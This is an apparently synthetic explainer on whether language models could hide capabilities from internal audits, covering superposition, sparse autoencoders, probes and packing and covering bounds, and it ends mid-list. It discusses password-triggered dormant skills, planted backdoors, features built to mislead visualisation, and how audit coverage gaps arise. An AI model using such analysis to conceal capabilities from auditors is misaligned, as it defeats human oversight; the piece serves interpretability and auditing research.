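# Could a trained model hide capabilities in directions auditors never probe?

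## What does it mean to hide a capability from an internal audit?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes what text is likely to come next. Its developers choose the data and the training procedure, and the procedure sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it computes. Nobody writes down what the finished model can do, so developers find out by testing, and their tests cover only the situations somebody thought to try.

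In an internal audit, auditors examine a model's weights, or the numbers it computes while producing an answer, to look for undisclosed capabilities or goals. A capability is something the model can do, such as writing working malware, even if it never does so in a test. Whether or not anyone intended to hide it, a capability is hidden from the audit if the model has it and nothing in the auditors' records gives them reason to suspect it when they finish.

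Hiding a capability from an internal audit raises three separate questions: whether a model's internals have room for a capability that the auditors' tools do not cover, whether training would put one there, and whether an auditor would notice it. There may be a great deal of room that training never uses, and auditors may misread a capability that their tools do cover.

### Activations, directions and features

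Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. The length of this list, d, is the layer's width. An activation is a vector, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space of d dimensions.

Auditors most often study activations from the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes the stream as a vector that every layer reads from and adds its result to. At any depth, it equals the token's starting vector plus everything earlier layers have added, and whatever a layer adds stays there until a later layer cancels it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, which is few for the amount of information it carries.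 The paper estimates that halfway through a 50-layer model, the preceding layers hold about 100 times as many neurons (single computing units) as the stream has dimensions.

Auditors cannot read the stream one coordinate at a time, because a single coordinate has no special meaning. An engineer could rotate the whole space, rotate the weights to match, and get a model that behaves identically. Directions are more promising because they may line up with features, the properties that a model represents or computes, such as "this text is in French" or "the subject of this sentence is plural". A direction is a unit vector, and its dot product with an activation (multiply matching entries, then add) gives the size of the activation along that direction.

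That hope has a name, the linear representation hypothesis. In the form that Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave it, each feature has its own direction, and an activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by how strongly it is present:

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

If features are stored linearly, the activation h is a sum of feature directions w, each multiplied by that feature's strength f. One argument for expecting this is that networks consist largely of linear operations. A neuron in the next layer can pick out a linearly stored feature in a single step, and any other format would take extra steps.

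Direct evidence shows that models represent some features as directions. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes a finding by Arditi and colleagues that one direction in the residual stream governs refusal in several publicly released chat models. The size of the activation along it predicts whether the model will decline a request, and adding or subtracting the direction turns refusal on or off. But Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish a weak hypothesis, that models represent some concepts as directions, from a strong one, that they represent all concepts this way. The weak hypothesis has good support, but the strong one has already failed in some models, so an auditor who searches only for directions could miss a dangerous capability that the model represents in some other way.

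### Three features in two dimensions

A layer of width d can represent more than d features by using directions that overlap slightly, which is called superposition. Overlap here is the absolute cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 0 for a right angle and 1 for the same line. The number of directions that fit with small overlap grows exponentially with d. If features had to be at right angles to one another, only d would fit, and an auditor could conceivably check them all.

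*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through a small example with three unit vectors in a plane, each representing one feature. The vectors are 120 degrees apart, so the dot product of any two is −½. If only feature 1 is active, with strength t, the dot products with the three vectors are t, −t/2 and −t/2. ReLU, a common operation in neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero, which gives t, 0 and 0. The readout is therefore exact at every strength, even though three features share two dimensions.

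When all three features are active at the same strength, the arrows cancel and the activation is the zero vector, just as it is when no feature is active. No decoder can distinguish these two cases, because it receives the same numbers in both.

A feature can also be missing from the simple readout but still recoverable. Suppose feature 1 has strength 1 and feature 2 has strength 0.4. The dot products are 0.8, −0.1 and −0.7, so only feature 1 remains after ReLU, even though feature 2 is also active. A decoder restricted to at most two active features would still recover both strengths, because only one such combination produces that arrow. Whether a feature is readable therefore depends on which other features are active and which decoder is used.

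Superposition therefore relies on sparsity, meaning that the number of features active at once, k, has to stay small. Elhage and colleagues saw this when they trained toy networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. The researchers said they did not know how much of this carries over to real networks.

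### How a sparse autoencoder works

An auditor of a real model has the activations but no list of directions. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small separate network that tries to work the list out. Researchers first run the model on a large body of text and record activations at one layer. Training the SAE then repeats a short cycle, which in the notation of Shi and colleagues has these steps:

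1. The encoder turns an activation h into a much longer list, z = σ(Uh + b). U is a matrix with one row per entry of the list, b holds offsets, and σ is a function such as ReLU that sets low values to zero.
2. The result z is the sparse code. It may have millions of entries, but nearly all of them are zero for any one token.
3. The decoder rebuilds the activation as ĥ = Dz + c. Each column of D is a direction, z determines how much of each to add, and c is a fixed offset.
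4. The loss is the squared distance between h and ĥ, usually plus a penalty on the total size of the code. Some designs drop the penalty and simply keep the k largest entries.
5. Training adjusts U, D and the offsets to lower the loss, and moves on to the next batch of activations.

The columns of D form the dictionary, and each column, together with the number that sets how active it is, is called a latent. Researchers prefer this word to "feature" because it is an open question whether a latent matches anything the model itself uses. They often grade an SAE by explained variance, the share of the variation in activations that its reconstructions reproduce. The standard loss doesn't measure what the model does with a direction, so a direction that varies a lot gets into the dictionary even if the model ignores it. Including a rarely active direction reduces the loss only slightly, however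 much depends on that direction.

### What an auditor does with the latents

Auditors label the latents, search for worrying ones, and test those by intervention. To label a latent, a person or another language model reads the passages on which it is most active and guesses what they have in common. The intervention is usually steering, which means adding a latent's direction to the activations while the model runs, or removing it, to see whether the behaviour changes.

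Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, carried out such an investigation at OpenAI, typically with an SAE of about two million latents. Their model had extra training on inaccurate health information and, as a side effect, had begun to misbehave on other subjects. They collected 35 pairs of answers, each with one acceptable and one misaligned answer to the same prompt. For every latent, they then estimated how much it had favoured the misaligned answer over the acceptable one. Measuring this exactly would have meant neutralising each latent and running the model again, which takes far too much computation to do two million times, so they approximated the effect from the slope of the model's error. This narrowed the search to 100 latents. The words most closely associated with them included "outrage", "fraudulent"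 and "hacker", and steering confirmed that many could push a model towards or away from misaligned behaviour.

A label based only on the text that activates a latent can miss how the latent affects the model's output. GPT-5 read the passages that most activated the top latent and described them as long-form political argument. When the researchers added the latent to a running model, the model produced aggressive, incendiary text, so they named the latent "provocative". An auditor who relied only on GPT-5's description might have classified it as political.

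Anthropic has also tried SAE features outside research, as one of the tools for assessing the alignment of its 2026 model Claude Opus 4.6, according to the model's system card (the published test report). Finding a hidden capability is harder than explaining the fault in the OpenAI case, though. Dupre la Tour and Mossing started with 35 examples of that fault, whereas auditors looking for a capability that has never appeared have no examples and must search the labels instead.

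A probe, by contrast, is a simple classifier that researchers fit to activations to detect one property named in advance. In an example from Levine, they would take unfinished sentences such as "The keys on the table", mark which have plural subjects, and look for a direction that separates the two groups. This takes few resources and often works very well. Researchers use a dictionary because a probe cannot find properties that no one has thought to look for.

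A high probe score does not show that the model uses a property, because many properties are readable even from networks with random weights. A property can also be present when the score is low. In an example from Shi and colleagues, two rare, independent features lie in opposite directions along a single line. A decoder with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly, but a linear probe can explain at most half of the variance of either.

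### Four ways to miss a capability

Sometimes the relevant direction is missing from the SAE's dictionary. The dictionary may be too small, or the training text may not have led the SAE to learn that direction. Sharkey and colleagues cite a case in which SAEs trained on general web-style text mostly lacked good latents for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted text had them. Refusal is a prominent behaviour of chat models, yet the choice of training text was enough to make the SAEs miss it. Experiments on what dictionaries miss suggest that such gaps are common.

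A dormant feature is one that the model can compute but that no input in the audit activates. For example, a model might use a skill only after a particular password. If the password never appears in the audit, the recorded activations contain no trace of the skill, so neither a probe nor even a perfect dictionary of those activations could reveal it. Testing better inputs or examining the weights would help.

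Auditors can also mislabel a latent that exists and becomes active during the audit. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues on BERT, an early language model, in which annotators looked for a common theme in the sentences that most activated a given coordinate. They found one in 80% of cases. They also found one in 82% of cases for directions chosen at random, compared with 14% for random sets of sentences. A convincing label is therefore weak evidence that the label is correct or that the model uses the direction.

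Finally, the capability may not be a single direction. Some models represent the days of the week as a circle in a two-dimensional plane, and a dictionary can only cover a curve with many latents that each respond to a small stretch of it. Researchers still dispute whether such circles are basic units or several ordinary features squeezed together. Other representations may be spread over several layers, while a standard SAE examines only one. More fundamentally, Sharkey and colleagues point out that SAEs decompose activations but don't describe the mechanisms that act on them. A skill could be a procedure that combines ordinary features, each already in the dictionary with a correct and harmless label.

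These failures need different remedies, so an audit's coverage can't be given as a single figure. Coverage means the share of a model's features, inputs or mechanisms that the audit would catch if they mattered, and readers can infer little about two of these from a figure for the third.

### Accident, selection and plant

Capabilities can end up hidden by accident. Training rewards good predictions, and a model picks up many skills in learning to make them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues observed in 2021 that developers and users routinely discover capabilities, some of them harmful, years after a model's training.

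Selection by training is a less familiar way for a capability to become hidden. As Levine explains, several different algorithms can fit the same training data equally well, and low error does not show which one training has found. Suppose a developer audits each version of a model and retrains whenever the auditors find something worrying. The process equally favours harmless versions and versions with a capability the auditors' tools happen to miss, because both pass the audit. This can happen without anyone intending it or the model planning it. Whether this pressure is strong enough to matter in real training is an empirical question.

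An attacker who tampers with the training data, or an employee with access to the weights, could deliberately plant a hidden capability. So could a researcher building a model organism, which is a model trained to have a known hidden behaviour so that others can test their detection methods on it. Someone who plants a capability can also prepare for the audit. Sharkey and colleagues note that it is possible to build models whose features look misleading under standard visualisation methods.

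The origins can mix. In the OpenAI case, the bad health advice was planted and the wider misbehaviour was an accidental result. A behaviour's origin also affects how far a test result generalises. Auditors who find a planted behaviour have shown only that they can find that one. An accidental capability might be easier to catch, because nothing shaped it around the auditors' tools, or harder, because nobody can tell them it exists.

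### Capabilities and goals

A capability is what a model can do, and a goal is what it tends to do. Levine gives the example of a drone, which can deliver a pizza or a bomb depending on its goal. Behaviour alone does not cleanly separate the two, because many combinations of goals and beliefs about the world fit the same actions. A model that never writes malware during an audit may lack the ability, or it may have the ability but have had no inclination or occasion to use it.

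Auditors who examine a model's internals still have to distinguish what the model can do from what it tends to do. Suppose they find a latent that responds to deception. Any model that can follow a detective story needs some representation of deception, so the latent is poor evidence that the model tends to deceive. Similarly, good evidence that a model has no hostile goals does not show what it could do for a user who has them.

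An experiment by Dupre la Tour and Mossing illustrates this, though that was not its purpose. They added latents from their search to a separate model that showed no misaligned behaviour, and it began to misbehave too. The simplest interpretation is that this model could already produce such answers but did not tend to. An auditor asked about its goals could fairly have reported nothing wrong, but would have needed something like the steering experiment to say what it could do.

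## How many distinct directions fit in a model's activations?

Superposition lets a layer of width d represent more than d features, provided that their directions overlap only slightly. Finding how many such directions fit is a packing problem, of a kind mathematicians have long studied in connection with error-correcting codes. The goal is to find the largest set of unit vectors in d dimensions in which no two overlap by more than a tolerance ε. When ε is 0, the largest set has d vectors. For most larger tolerances, nobody knows the exact maximum, but a simple argument gives a lower bound and harder ones give upper bounds.

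We can work out numbers using d = 4,096, the width of the residual stream in Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta.

### A lower bound from spherical caps

Unit vectors are points on a sphere of radius 1. For any unit vector u, the directions that overlap with u by more than ε form two caps, one centred on u and the other on −u, because overlap doesn't depend on sign.

In high dimensions these caps are tiny. The squared entries of a unit vector add up to 1, so they average 1/d, and the dot product of a random direction with u typically has magnitude about 1/√d. For d = 4,096 that is 1/64, or about 0.016. The dot products closely follow a bell curve with this standard deviation, so a dot product of 0.1 is 6.4 standard deviations from zero. A standard estimate is that each cap takes up at most exp(−dε²/2) of the sphere.

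A greedy procedure then builds the packing:

1. Pick any direction and rule out the two caps around it, which together take up at most 2exp(−dε²/2) of the sphere.
2. Pick any direction that is still allowed and rule out its two caps as well.
3. Carry on until no allowed direction remains.

After N picks, the caps cover at most a fraction N × 2exp(−dε²/2) of the sphere. The procedure can't stop until they cover all of it, so N is at least ½exp(dε²/2).

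With ε = 0.1, the exponent dε²/2 is 4,096 × 0.01 / 2 = 20.48. Since exp(20.48) is about 7.8 × 10⁸, at least half that many directions fit, or 3.9 × 10⁸. With ε = 0.2, the exponent is 81.92 and the guarantee rises to about 1.9 × 10³⁵ directions. With ε = 0.05, the exponent is 5.12 and the argument is too weak to be useful, because it guarantees 84 directions when an orthogonal basis already has 4,096.

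The exponential overstates the size of a cap. *On kissing numbers and spherical codes in high dimensions* (Jenssen, Joos and Perkins, 2018) gives the exact area, which raises the three guarantees to about 730, 7 × 10⁹ and 3 × 10³⁷. According to *Exponential decay of intersection volume* (2021), nobody improved on this easy bound for over six decades, until Jenssen and colleagues raised it by a factor proportional to d. Their result is for the version of the problem that allows directions to point opposite ways. At ε = 0.1 and d = 4,096, their factor is about 17, which is small compared with an exponential.

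### Random directions do almost as well

Packing many directions into the space does not require careful arrangement, which matters because training does not run a greedy search over the sphere. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) builds its directions by setting every entry to +1/√d or −1/√d at random. Any two such vectors overlap by more than ε with probability at most 2exp(−dε²/2), the same expression as before. A list of m vectors has about m²/2 pairs, so a list in which no pair overlaps by more than ε exists whenever m is below exp(dε²/4). For d = 4,096 and ε = 0.1, that is about 28,000 vectors.

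This is far short of 3.9 × 10⁸ because it requires every pair to pass at the first attempt. If we instead draw ½exp(dε²/2) random vectors and allow some pairs to fail, the average number of failing pairs is at most half the number of vectors. Deleting one vector from each failing pair then leaves, on average, at least half the vectors, or about 2 × 10⁸ directions. A model would therefore not need a carefully designed arrangement to have hundreds of millions of directions within a tolerance of 0.1.

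Sign vectors are also binary strings. Two of them overlap by at most 0.1 when they agree in 45% to 55% of their positions. A set of nearly orthogonal sign vectors is therefore an error-correcting code, and the greedy argument gives what coding theorists call the Gilbert–Varshamov bound.

Levine derives the same exponential growth from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. Given n points in a space of any dimension, the lemma guarantees a linear map into a space of d dimensions, where d is about log(n)/ε² up to a constant, that changes the distances between the points by a factor of at most 1 + ε. If the points are the origin and n mutually orthogonal unit vectors, the mapped vectors are still nearly orthogonal, because distances determine angles. Solving for n gives a number of directions that grows like exp(cε²d) for some constant c.

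Jain (2026) shows in *The Sharp Dimension Bound in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss Lemma* that, for the hardest sets of n points in D dimensions, the smallest dimension such compression can reach is, up to a constant factor, the least of D, n − 1 and log(2 + ε²n)/ε². When n is around 1/ε², the last expression is about as large as n, so the map saves nothing. It saves many dimensions only when n is much larger than 1/ε².

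### Upper limits

The Welch bound comes from a short calculation. Write the dot products of n unit vectors in an n-by-n table, called a Gram matrix, with 1s down the diagonal. Because the vectors live in d dimensions, the matrix has at most d nonzero eigenvalues, and these add up to n. Their squares therefore add up to at least n²/d. The squares of the eigenvalues have the same total as the squares of all the entries, so after subtracting the diagonal,

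average squared overlap ≥ (n − d) / (d(n − 1)).

In any set of 16 million directions in 4,096 dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by 0.0156 or more. This bound is almost exactly 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions.

Solved for n, the inequality gives an upper limit on the number of directions, but only for tolerances below 1/√d. In 4,096 dimensions, it allows at most 6,936 directions at ε = 0.01. At ε = 1/64, which equals 1/√d here, it no longer gives a limit, and the true maximum jumps. Kerdock codes, a classical construction from coding theory, supply 2,049 orthogonal bases of 4,096 directions each, or 8,392,704 directions in total. Directions from different bases overlap by exactly 1/64. The greedy argument guarantees only 84 directions, even at the much looser tolerance of 0.05.

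For larger tolerances, Alon, in *Perturbed identity matrices have high rank*, describes a trick that he first published in 2003. Raise every entry of the Gram matrix to the power p. The diagonal stays at 1, while an overlap of ε shrinks to εᵖ. The rank (the number of nonzero eigenvalues) grows, but only to a known maximum. Applying the Welch calculation to the new matrix, with a well-chosen p, gives

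d ≥ c · log n / (ε² log(1/ε))

for some constant c. Rearranged, this makes log n at most a constant times dε² log(1/ε). The greedy lower bound on log n is about dε²/2, so the two differ by a factor that depends only on the logarithm of the tolerance and a constant. Exponential growth in dε² is therefore roughly the truth, and no cleverer packing can escape it by much. As a source of actual numbers, the method is poor. At ε = 0.1 and d = 4,096 the best power is the 110th, and the resulting limit is about 10²²⁰.

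Kabatiansky and Levenshtein's bound for spherical codes, which are sets of unit vectors with a minimum angle between them, is much tighter. In the form given in *Sphere packing bounds via spherical codes* (2012), and writing s for √(1 − ε²), the sine of that angle, it is

(log n)/d ≲ ((1 + s)/2s) log((1 + s)/2s) − ((1 − s)/2s) log((1 − s)/2s).

At ε = 0.1 the right-hand side is 0.0176. Multiplying by 4,096 gives 72.1, and exp(72.1) is about 10³¹. *Exponential improvements for superball packing upper bounds* (2019) states the bound in the limit of growing dimension, so at any fixed width these figures are estimates, not strict upper bounds. Later improvements do not help here. *The entrywise calculus and dimension-free positivity preservers* (2025) reports a constant-factor improvement for angles below about 63 degrees, but overlaps of 0.1 and 0.2 correspond to angles of 84 and 78 degrees.

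For d = 4,096, the bounds compare as follows:

| Tolerance ε | In units of 1/√d | Greedy bound, ½exp(dε²/2) | Greedy bound, exact cap area | Kabatiansky–Levenshtein estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.2 | 84 | 730 | 10⁹ |
| 0.1 | 6.4 | 4 × 10⁸ | 7 × 10⁹ | 10³¹ |
| 0.2 | 12.8 | 2 × 10³⁵ | 3 × 10³⁷ | 10¹⁰² |

At a tolerance of 0.1, the maximum number of distinct directions is therefore between 7 × 10⁹ and roughly 10³¹. Even the lower end is more than 400 times the size of a dictionary with 16 million entries, which is eight times as many entries as Dupre la Tour and Mossing typically used at OpenAI.

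### Why the tolerance decides everything

The exponent grows with the square of the tolerance, so doubling the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.2 quadruples the exponent and raises exp(20.48) to its fourth power. Doubling the model's width has a smaller effect because it only doubles the exponent. At a tolerance of 0.1, going from 4,096 to 8,192 dimensions raises the guaranteed number of directions from 4 × 10⁸ to 3 × 10¹⁷.

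How many directions a tolerance of 0.05 or 0.1 allows depends on how it compares with 1/√d, the typical overlap between random directions. If the tolerance is below 1/√d, the Welch bound limits the number of directions to close to d, unless the tolerance is very near 1/√d. If the tolerance is a fixed multiple of 1/√d, the number grows only polynomially as the model gets wider, as *Counting sheaves using spherical codes* (2012) explains. Kerdock codes, for example, supply about d²/2 directions. The number can grow exponentially only if the tolerance stays fixed as d increases.

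The claim that a model has room for exponentially many features is incomplete without a tolerance for overlap between their directions. Llama's residual stream should fit a few thousand directions at a tolerance of 0.01 and at least 10³⁷ at 0.2. Geometry alone can't determine the right tolerance for a model, which depends on how many features are active at once and how later layers read them. The model also may not be able to use every direction that fits.

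### The auditor's problem is covering

An auditor with a fixed list of directions wants every direction the model might use to be close to one on the list. Mathematicians call this covering. The greedy packing procedure stops only when every remaining direction overlaps with a chosen one by more than ε, so a finished packing also covers the sphere at the same cosine threshold.

The cap argument that guarantees room for the model's directions also sets a minimum length for the auditor's list. Each direction on the list covers two caps, one around it and one around its opposite, and the caps can cover the whole sphere only if their areas add up to at least the sphere's area. For every possible direction to have a cosine of at least 0.1 in absolute value with some direction on the list, the list would need at least 7 × 10⁹ entries. For a cosine of at least 0.2, it would need at least 3 × 10³⁷.

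Smaller lists still match most directions to some extent. Suppose that the dictionary has 16 million random entries and the model uses some other random direction. The cosine of the best match (again ignoring sign) can be worked out in three steps:

1. Let p be the chance that one entry overlaps with the model's direction by more than t. The chance that none of the 16 million does so is very nearly exp(−16,000,000 × p).
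2. This equals one half when 16,000,000 × p is 0.693, which makes p about 4.3 × 10⁻⁸.
3. In 4,096 dimensions, overlaps exceed 5.47 standard deviations with that probability. One standard deviation is 1/64, so t is 5.47/64, or about 0.085.

Half the time, then, the best match in the dictionary has a cosine below about 0.085, so it captures less than 1% (0.085² ≈ 0.007) of the direction's squared length. If the model's feature were active at strength 1, the reading along that entry would change by at most about 0.085. A hundred other features of the same strength, along random directions, would typically change the reading by √100/64, or about 0.16, so an auditor watching only that entry would probably not notice the feature.

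The typical best match improves very slowly as a random dictionary grows. A dictionary a hundred times larger, with 1.6 billion entries, raises it only to about 0.097.

A cosine of 0.8 is a more reasonable standard for calling two directions a match. It corresponds to an angle of 36.9 degrees, whose sine is 0.6. A cap with this angular radius has a smaller area than half a sphere of radius 0.6, and area scales as the radius to the power d − 1, so the two caps around an entry take up at most 0.6⁴⁰⁹⁵ of the unit sphere. A list that covers the sphere therefore needs at least 3 × 10⁹⁰⁸ entries, however well they are arranged. The exact area given by Jenssen and colleagues raises the minimum to about 2 × 10⁹¹⁰, so no auditor could build a dictionary that covers the sphere at this standard.

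### A basis already records everything

However, any 4,096 linearly independent directions form a basis for the activation space, so no direction lies outside their span. An activation's dot products with those directions determine it completely.

To see why, write a hidden feature's direction w as a combination of the basis directions, w = c₁b₁ + c₂b₂ + … + c_d b_d. Its dot product with an activation h is then the same combination of numbers that the auditor has already recorded:

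w·h = c₁(b₁·h) + c₂(b₂·h) + … + c_d(b_d·h).

In two dimensions, an auditor who has recorded an activation's horizontal and vertical coordinates, x and y, can calculate its component along any other direction. For example, the component along a line at 30 degrees to the horizontal is about 0.87x + 0.5y.

Raw activations are already expressed in a basis, so auditors don't need to choose one. An auditor who saves them can compute the component along any direction, including those absent from the SAE's dictionary. The auditor can also recover whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct by subtracting the reconstruction from the original activation.

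At a layer that the auditors have recorded, and on inputs that they have run, their instruments therefore reach every part of the space, so a capability cannot hide in a part they miss. But the auditors don't know which coefficients c₁ to c_d give the reading that would reveal the capability.

How hard those coefficients are to find depends heavily on whether the auditor has examples with and without the property. With enough examples, the auditor can fit a probe by ordinary regression with 4,096 unknowns. This doesn't require trying directions one at a time, so the size of the sphere is not an obstacle. Without examples, the auditor has no target to fit, and the covering number is the number of substantially different guesses.

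Recording an activation is much easier than knowing which directions to read in it. A calculation based on a formula from Shi and colleagues shows that a d-dimensional activation can take at most (1 + 2R/δ)ᵈ distinguishable values, if each coordinate ranges from −R to R and the smallest distinguishable step is δ. With 256 levels per coordinate, a complete record of one activation in 4,096 dimensions takes 32,768 bits, or 4 kilobytes. A list of every direction worth reading, at a cosine of 0.8, would have more than 10⁹⁰⁸ entries.

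### Real activations are not spread evenly

The covering figure applies if a feature's direction could lie anywhere on the sphere and the auditor must cover every possibility. Activations in real models are spread much less evenly. An SAE learns directions along which the recorded activations vary, so comparing it with a random dictionary understates the auditor's coverage.

In *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) offer some evidence of this unevenness. They examined 40 released matrices of directions, including 24 SAE dictionaries and 16 weight matrices from a model. For each matrix, they calculated the average squared interference between directions under the best possible linear readout and divided it by the minimum allowed by a Welch-type bound. The ratio is 1 exactly when every direction stands apart from the rest of the list to the same degree,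 and it rises when some directions crowd together while others are isolated.

The ratio was between 1.0055 and 1.2018 for the 40 released matrices, compared with between 1.0000 and 1.0005 for random lists of the same shape. Borobia and colleagues also compared SAEs trained on a language model with SAEs trained in the same way on a randomly initialised copy of it. In all ten layers compared, the ratio fell to between 1.0038 and 1.0065 for the untrained copy, so most of the unevenness reflects what the model had learned and not the process of fitting an SAE. However, the spread can increase a good deal without changing the ratio much, and the ratio doesn't estimate how many entries a sufficient dictionary would need.

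If all the relevant directions lay in a known 100-dimensional subspace, the calculation that gave 10⁹⁰⁸ would give about 10²², and in a 10-dimensional subspace it would give about 100. Restrictions this strong are hypothetical for a whole model, but they may be realistic for a narrow topic, where an auditor can collect relevant text and see which directions the activations occupy.

An auditor can learn about such restrictions only from the recorded activations, which mostly reflect common features. A feature that is active on one token in a billion can have a direction well away from where those activations are concentrated. The worst-case count is therefore much too pessimistic for features that appear often in the auditor's data, but the data narrow the search far less for very rare features.

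## How many of those directions can a model put to use?

A packing count includes every direction that is nearly orthogonal to the rest. A model can use one of these directions only if an earlier layer computes its feature, later layers can read that feature while others are active, and the weights have capacity left for any knowledge that goes with it. These requirements leave far fewer usable directions than the 7 × 10⁹ that fit in Llama 3.1 8B's residual stream at an overlap of 0.1.

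### Reading features with one linear map

A layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of the activation with a probe vector, usually a row of the layer's weight matrix. Suppose k of the model's m features are active, each with a strength between −1 and 1. The reading is then the feature's own strength plus interference, a small contribution from every other active feature whose direction overlaps with the probe.

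Garg and colleagues ask how wide a layer must be for one fixed set of probes to read each of m features with an error below η, whichever k features are active. Their construction uses each feature's own direction as its probe and keeps all overlaps between directions below η/k. The error then stays below k × η/k = η, even if all k contributions have the same sign. The number of directions that fit in d dimensions grows exponentially with d times the square of the allowed overlap, so a width d of order k² log m / η² is enough.

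With η = 0.5, a threshold halfway between 0 and 1 separates a fully active feature from an inactive one. For d = 4,096 and k = 5, overlaps must stay below 0.1, and even the cruder greedy bound guarantees 390 million features. At k = 10, overlaps must stay below 0.05, and the greedy bound guarantees only about 730 features, fewer than the 4,096 in an orthogonal basis. At k = 20, it guarantees about nine, so the generic construction is no longer useful.

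At this particular width, the 8.4 million Kerdock directions do better and stay readable for any k up to 31. But this requires a very precise arrangement, and at k = 33 the Welch bound limits any set with small enough overlaps to about 69,000 directions.

Garg and colleagues also prove that no choice of directions and probes does much better than their construction:

1. Write the dot product of every probe with every feature direction in an m-by-m table. The diagonal entries must be close to 1, because each probe has to read its own feature. The rank of the table is at most d.
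2. By Alon's rank bound, a table like this has high rank if all its other entries are small. If d is too low, every group of about m/4k features must therefore contain a pair in which one feature's probe picks up more than η/k from the other.
3. Draw the features as points and join each such pair with a line. Turán's theorem sets a minimum number of lines for a graph in which no large group of points is free of them. Here the minimum is high enough that some probe must pick up more than η/k from at least 2k other features.
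4. At least k of those features push the reading in the same direction. If exactly those k are active, the error exceeds η.

The width must therefore be at least of order (k²/log k) × log(m/k), which is nearly quadratic in k. The proof doesn't specify the constant, so it gives no number for Llama.

Adding an offset and a ReLU to each probe does not change this growth rate. For features that are either on or off, a ReLU can separate the two cases only if the dot product already separates them. This also holds for the three features in a plane that a ReLU recovers exactly, because only one of them is active at a time. A standard ReLU SAE encodes activations this way, so an auditor's dictionary has the same limit as the model's next layer.

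The proof allows a feature's probe to differ from its direction, which can produce geometry that would mislead an auditor. In one construction by Garg and colleagues, all the feature directions have cosines of about 0.9 with one another, while each probe has a cosine of only about 0.1 with its own feature's direction. The probes still read every feature accurately because each is nearly orthogonal to the other features' directions. An auditor who merged directions with a cosine above 0.8 would count all these features as one. However, the construction needs vectors about three times as long and raises the bound on the width by a factor of 256. If all vectors must have a length near 1, feature directions and probes nearly coincide again.

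### Nonlinear recovery and typical inputs

A nonlinear decoder can work with a width that grows only roughly linearly with k. Basis pursuit, a standard method from compressed sensing, picks the combination of features with the smallest total strength from all those that would produce the observed activation. For random directions, a width of order k log(m/k) is enough for it to recover every combination of k features exactly.

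A counting argument explains the linear growth. If two different combinations of k features produced the same activation, their difference would be a combination of at most 2k directions that cancelled to zero. There are roughly (m/k)²ᵏ ways to choose 2k features, and the chance that the directions in a given set can nearly cancel falls exponentially with d. Once d is larger than a constant times k log(m/k), it is very unlikely that any set cancels, so each activation almost certainly comes from only one sparse combination of features.

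A transformer layer does not solve an optimisation problem, so a feature that only basis pursuit can recover may be useless to the next layer. Several layers together might be better able to recover it. An auditor who knew the feature directions could run the optimisation separately, but auditors usually don't know them.

The quadratic requirement comes from the worst case, in which all the interference on one probe has the same sign. For random directions and a random choice of active features, the contributions partly cancel, so the interference has a standard deviation of about √(k/d), which grows with the square root of k instead of with k. Choosing the directions carefully can't improve much on this, because Borobia and colleagues prove that the Welch bound's minimum for the average squared overlap also applies to the interference in any linear readout that reads each feature at its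 true strength.

At k = 20 and d = 4,096, the standard deviation is 0.07, so an error of 0.5 is more than seven standard deviations. If the model had 390 million features and read each with a threshold of 0.5, only about one random input in 6,000 would produce a false reading. At k = 50, each input would produce about 1,200 false readings, although a higher threshold would remove most of them.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, calculate where such readouts begin to fail for features that are on or off and have random directions. For 400 million features in 4,096 dimensions, their formula for recovering features with one well-chosen threshold puts the limit at about k = 49, and a result they cite for sparse optimisation without noise puts it at about 140. Both formulas are exact only as the numbers of features and dimensions approach infinity,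 so these limits are estimates. The worst-case construction guarantees this many features only up to k = 5.

Someone who could choose which features are active could pick the ones that interfere most with a given probe, and the k² requirement would apply again. Ordinary text is somewhere in between, because features related to the same subject tend to be active together.

### Computing features takes parameters

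A model has to compute a feature before a layer can read it. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) studies networks that compute m features at once, each the AND of two input features. For example, a feature might be active exactly when a text is about banking and asks for a password.

Their lower bound comes from counting parameter settings. If a single network design can produce any list of m such ANDs, in any order, it needs a different setting for each ordered list, because each is a different function. Ten outputs can be put in 10! = 3,628,800 orders, and distinguishing them takes at least 22 bits. For m outputs, the order alone takes about m log₂ m bits. If each parameter stores a fixed number of bits, the network needs on the order of m log m parameters.

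The number of features that n neurons can represent grows exponentially with n, provided few features are active at once. The number that a fixed number of layers of n neurons can compute grows no faster than about n²/log n, because each layer has only about n² parameters.

Setting constants aside, ten billion parameters would allow about 350 million computed features, since 350 million times its base-2 logarithm is about ten billion. One layer of Llama 3.1 8B has about 218 million parameters, which would allow about nine million features, far below the packing count for the same layer.

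Networks that are wrong on a small enough share of inputs still need on the order of m log m bits. Adler and Shavit show this by choosing functions that differ from one another on a large share of inputs, like the codewords of an error-correcting code, so a network that makes few mistakes still has to distinguish between them.

They also give a construction that comes close to the lower bound. When each input feature takes part in only a few ANDs, it works roughly like this:

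1. The network assigns each AND a small random set of neurons, which Adler and Shavit call an output channel.
2. Each of the two input features adds 1 to every neuron in the set when it is active.
3. An offset subtracts 1 and a ReLU removes negative values, so the neurons stay on only if both inputs are active.
4. The network averages over the set to obtain the answer, then encodes all the answers again in the shared neurons and removes the remaining noise with another threshold.

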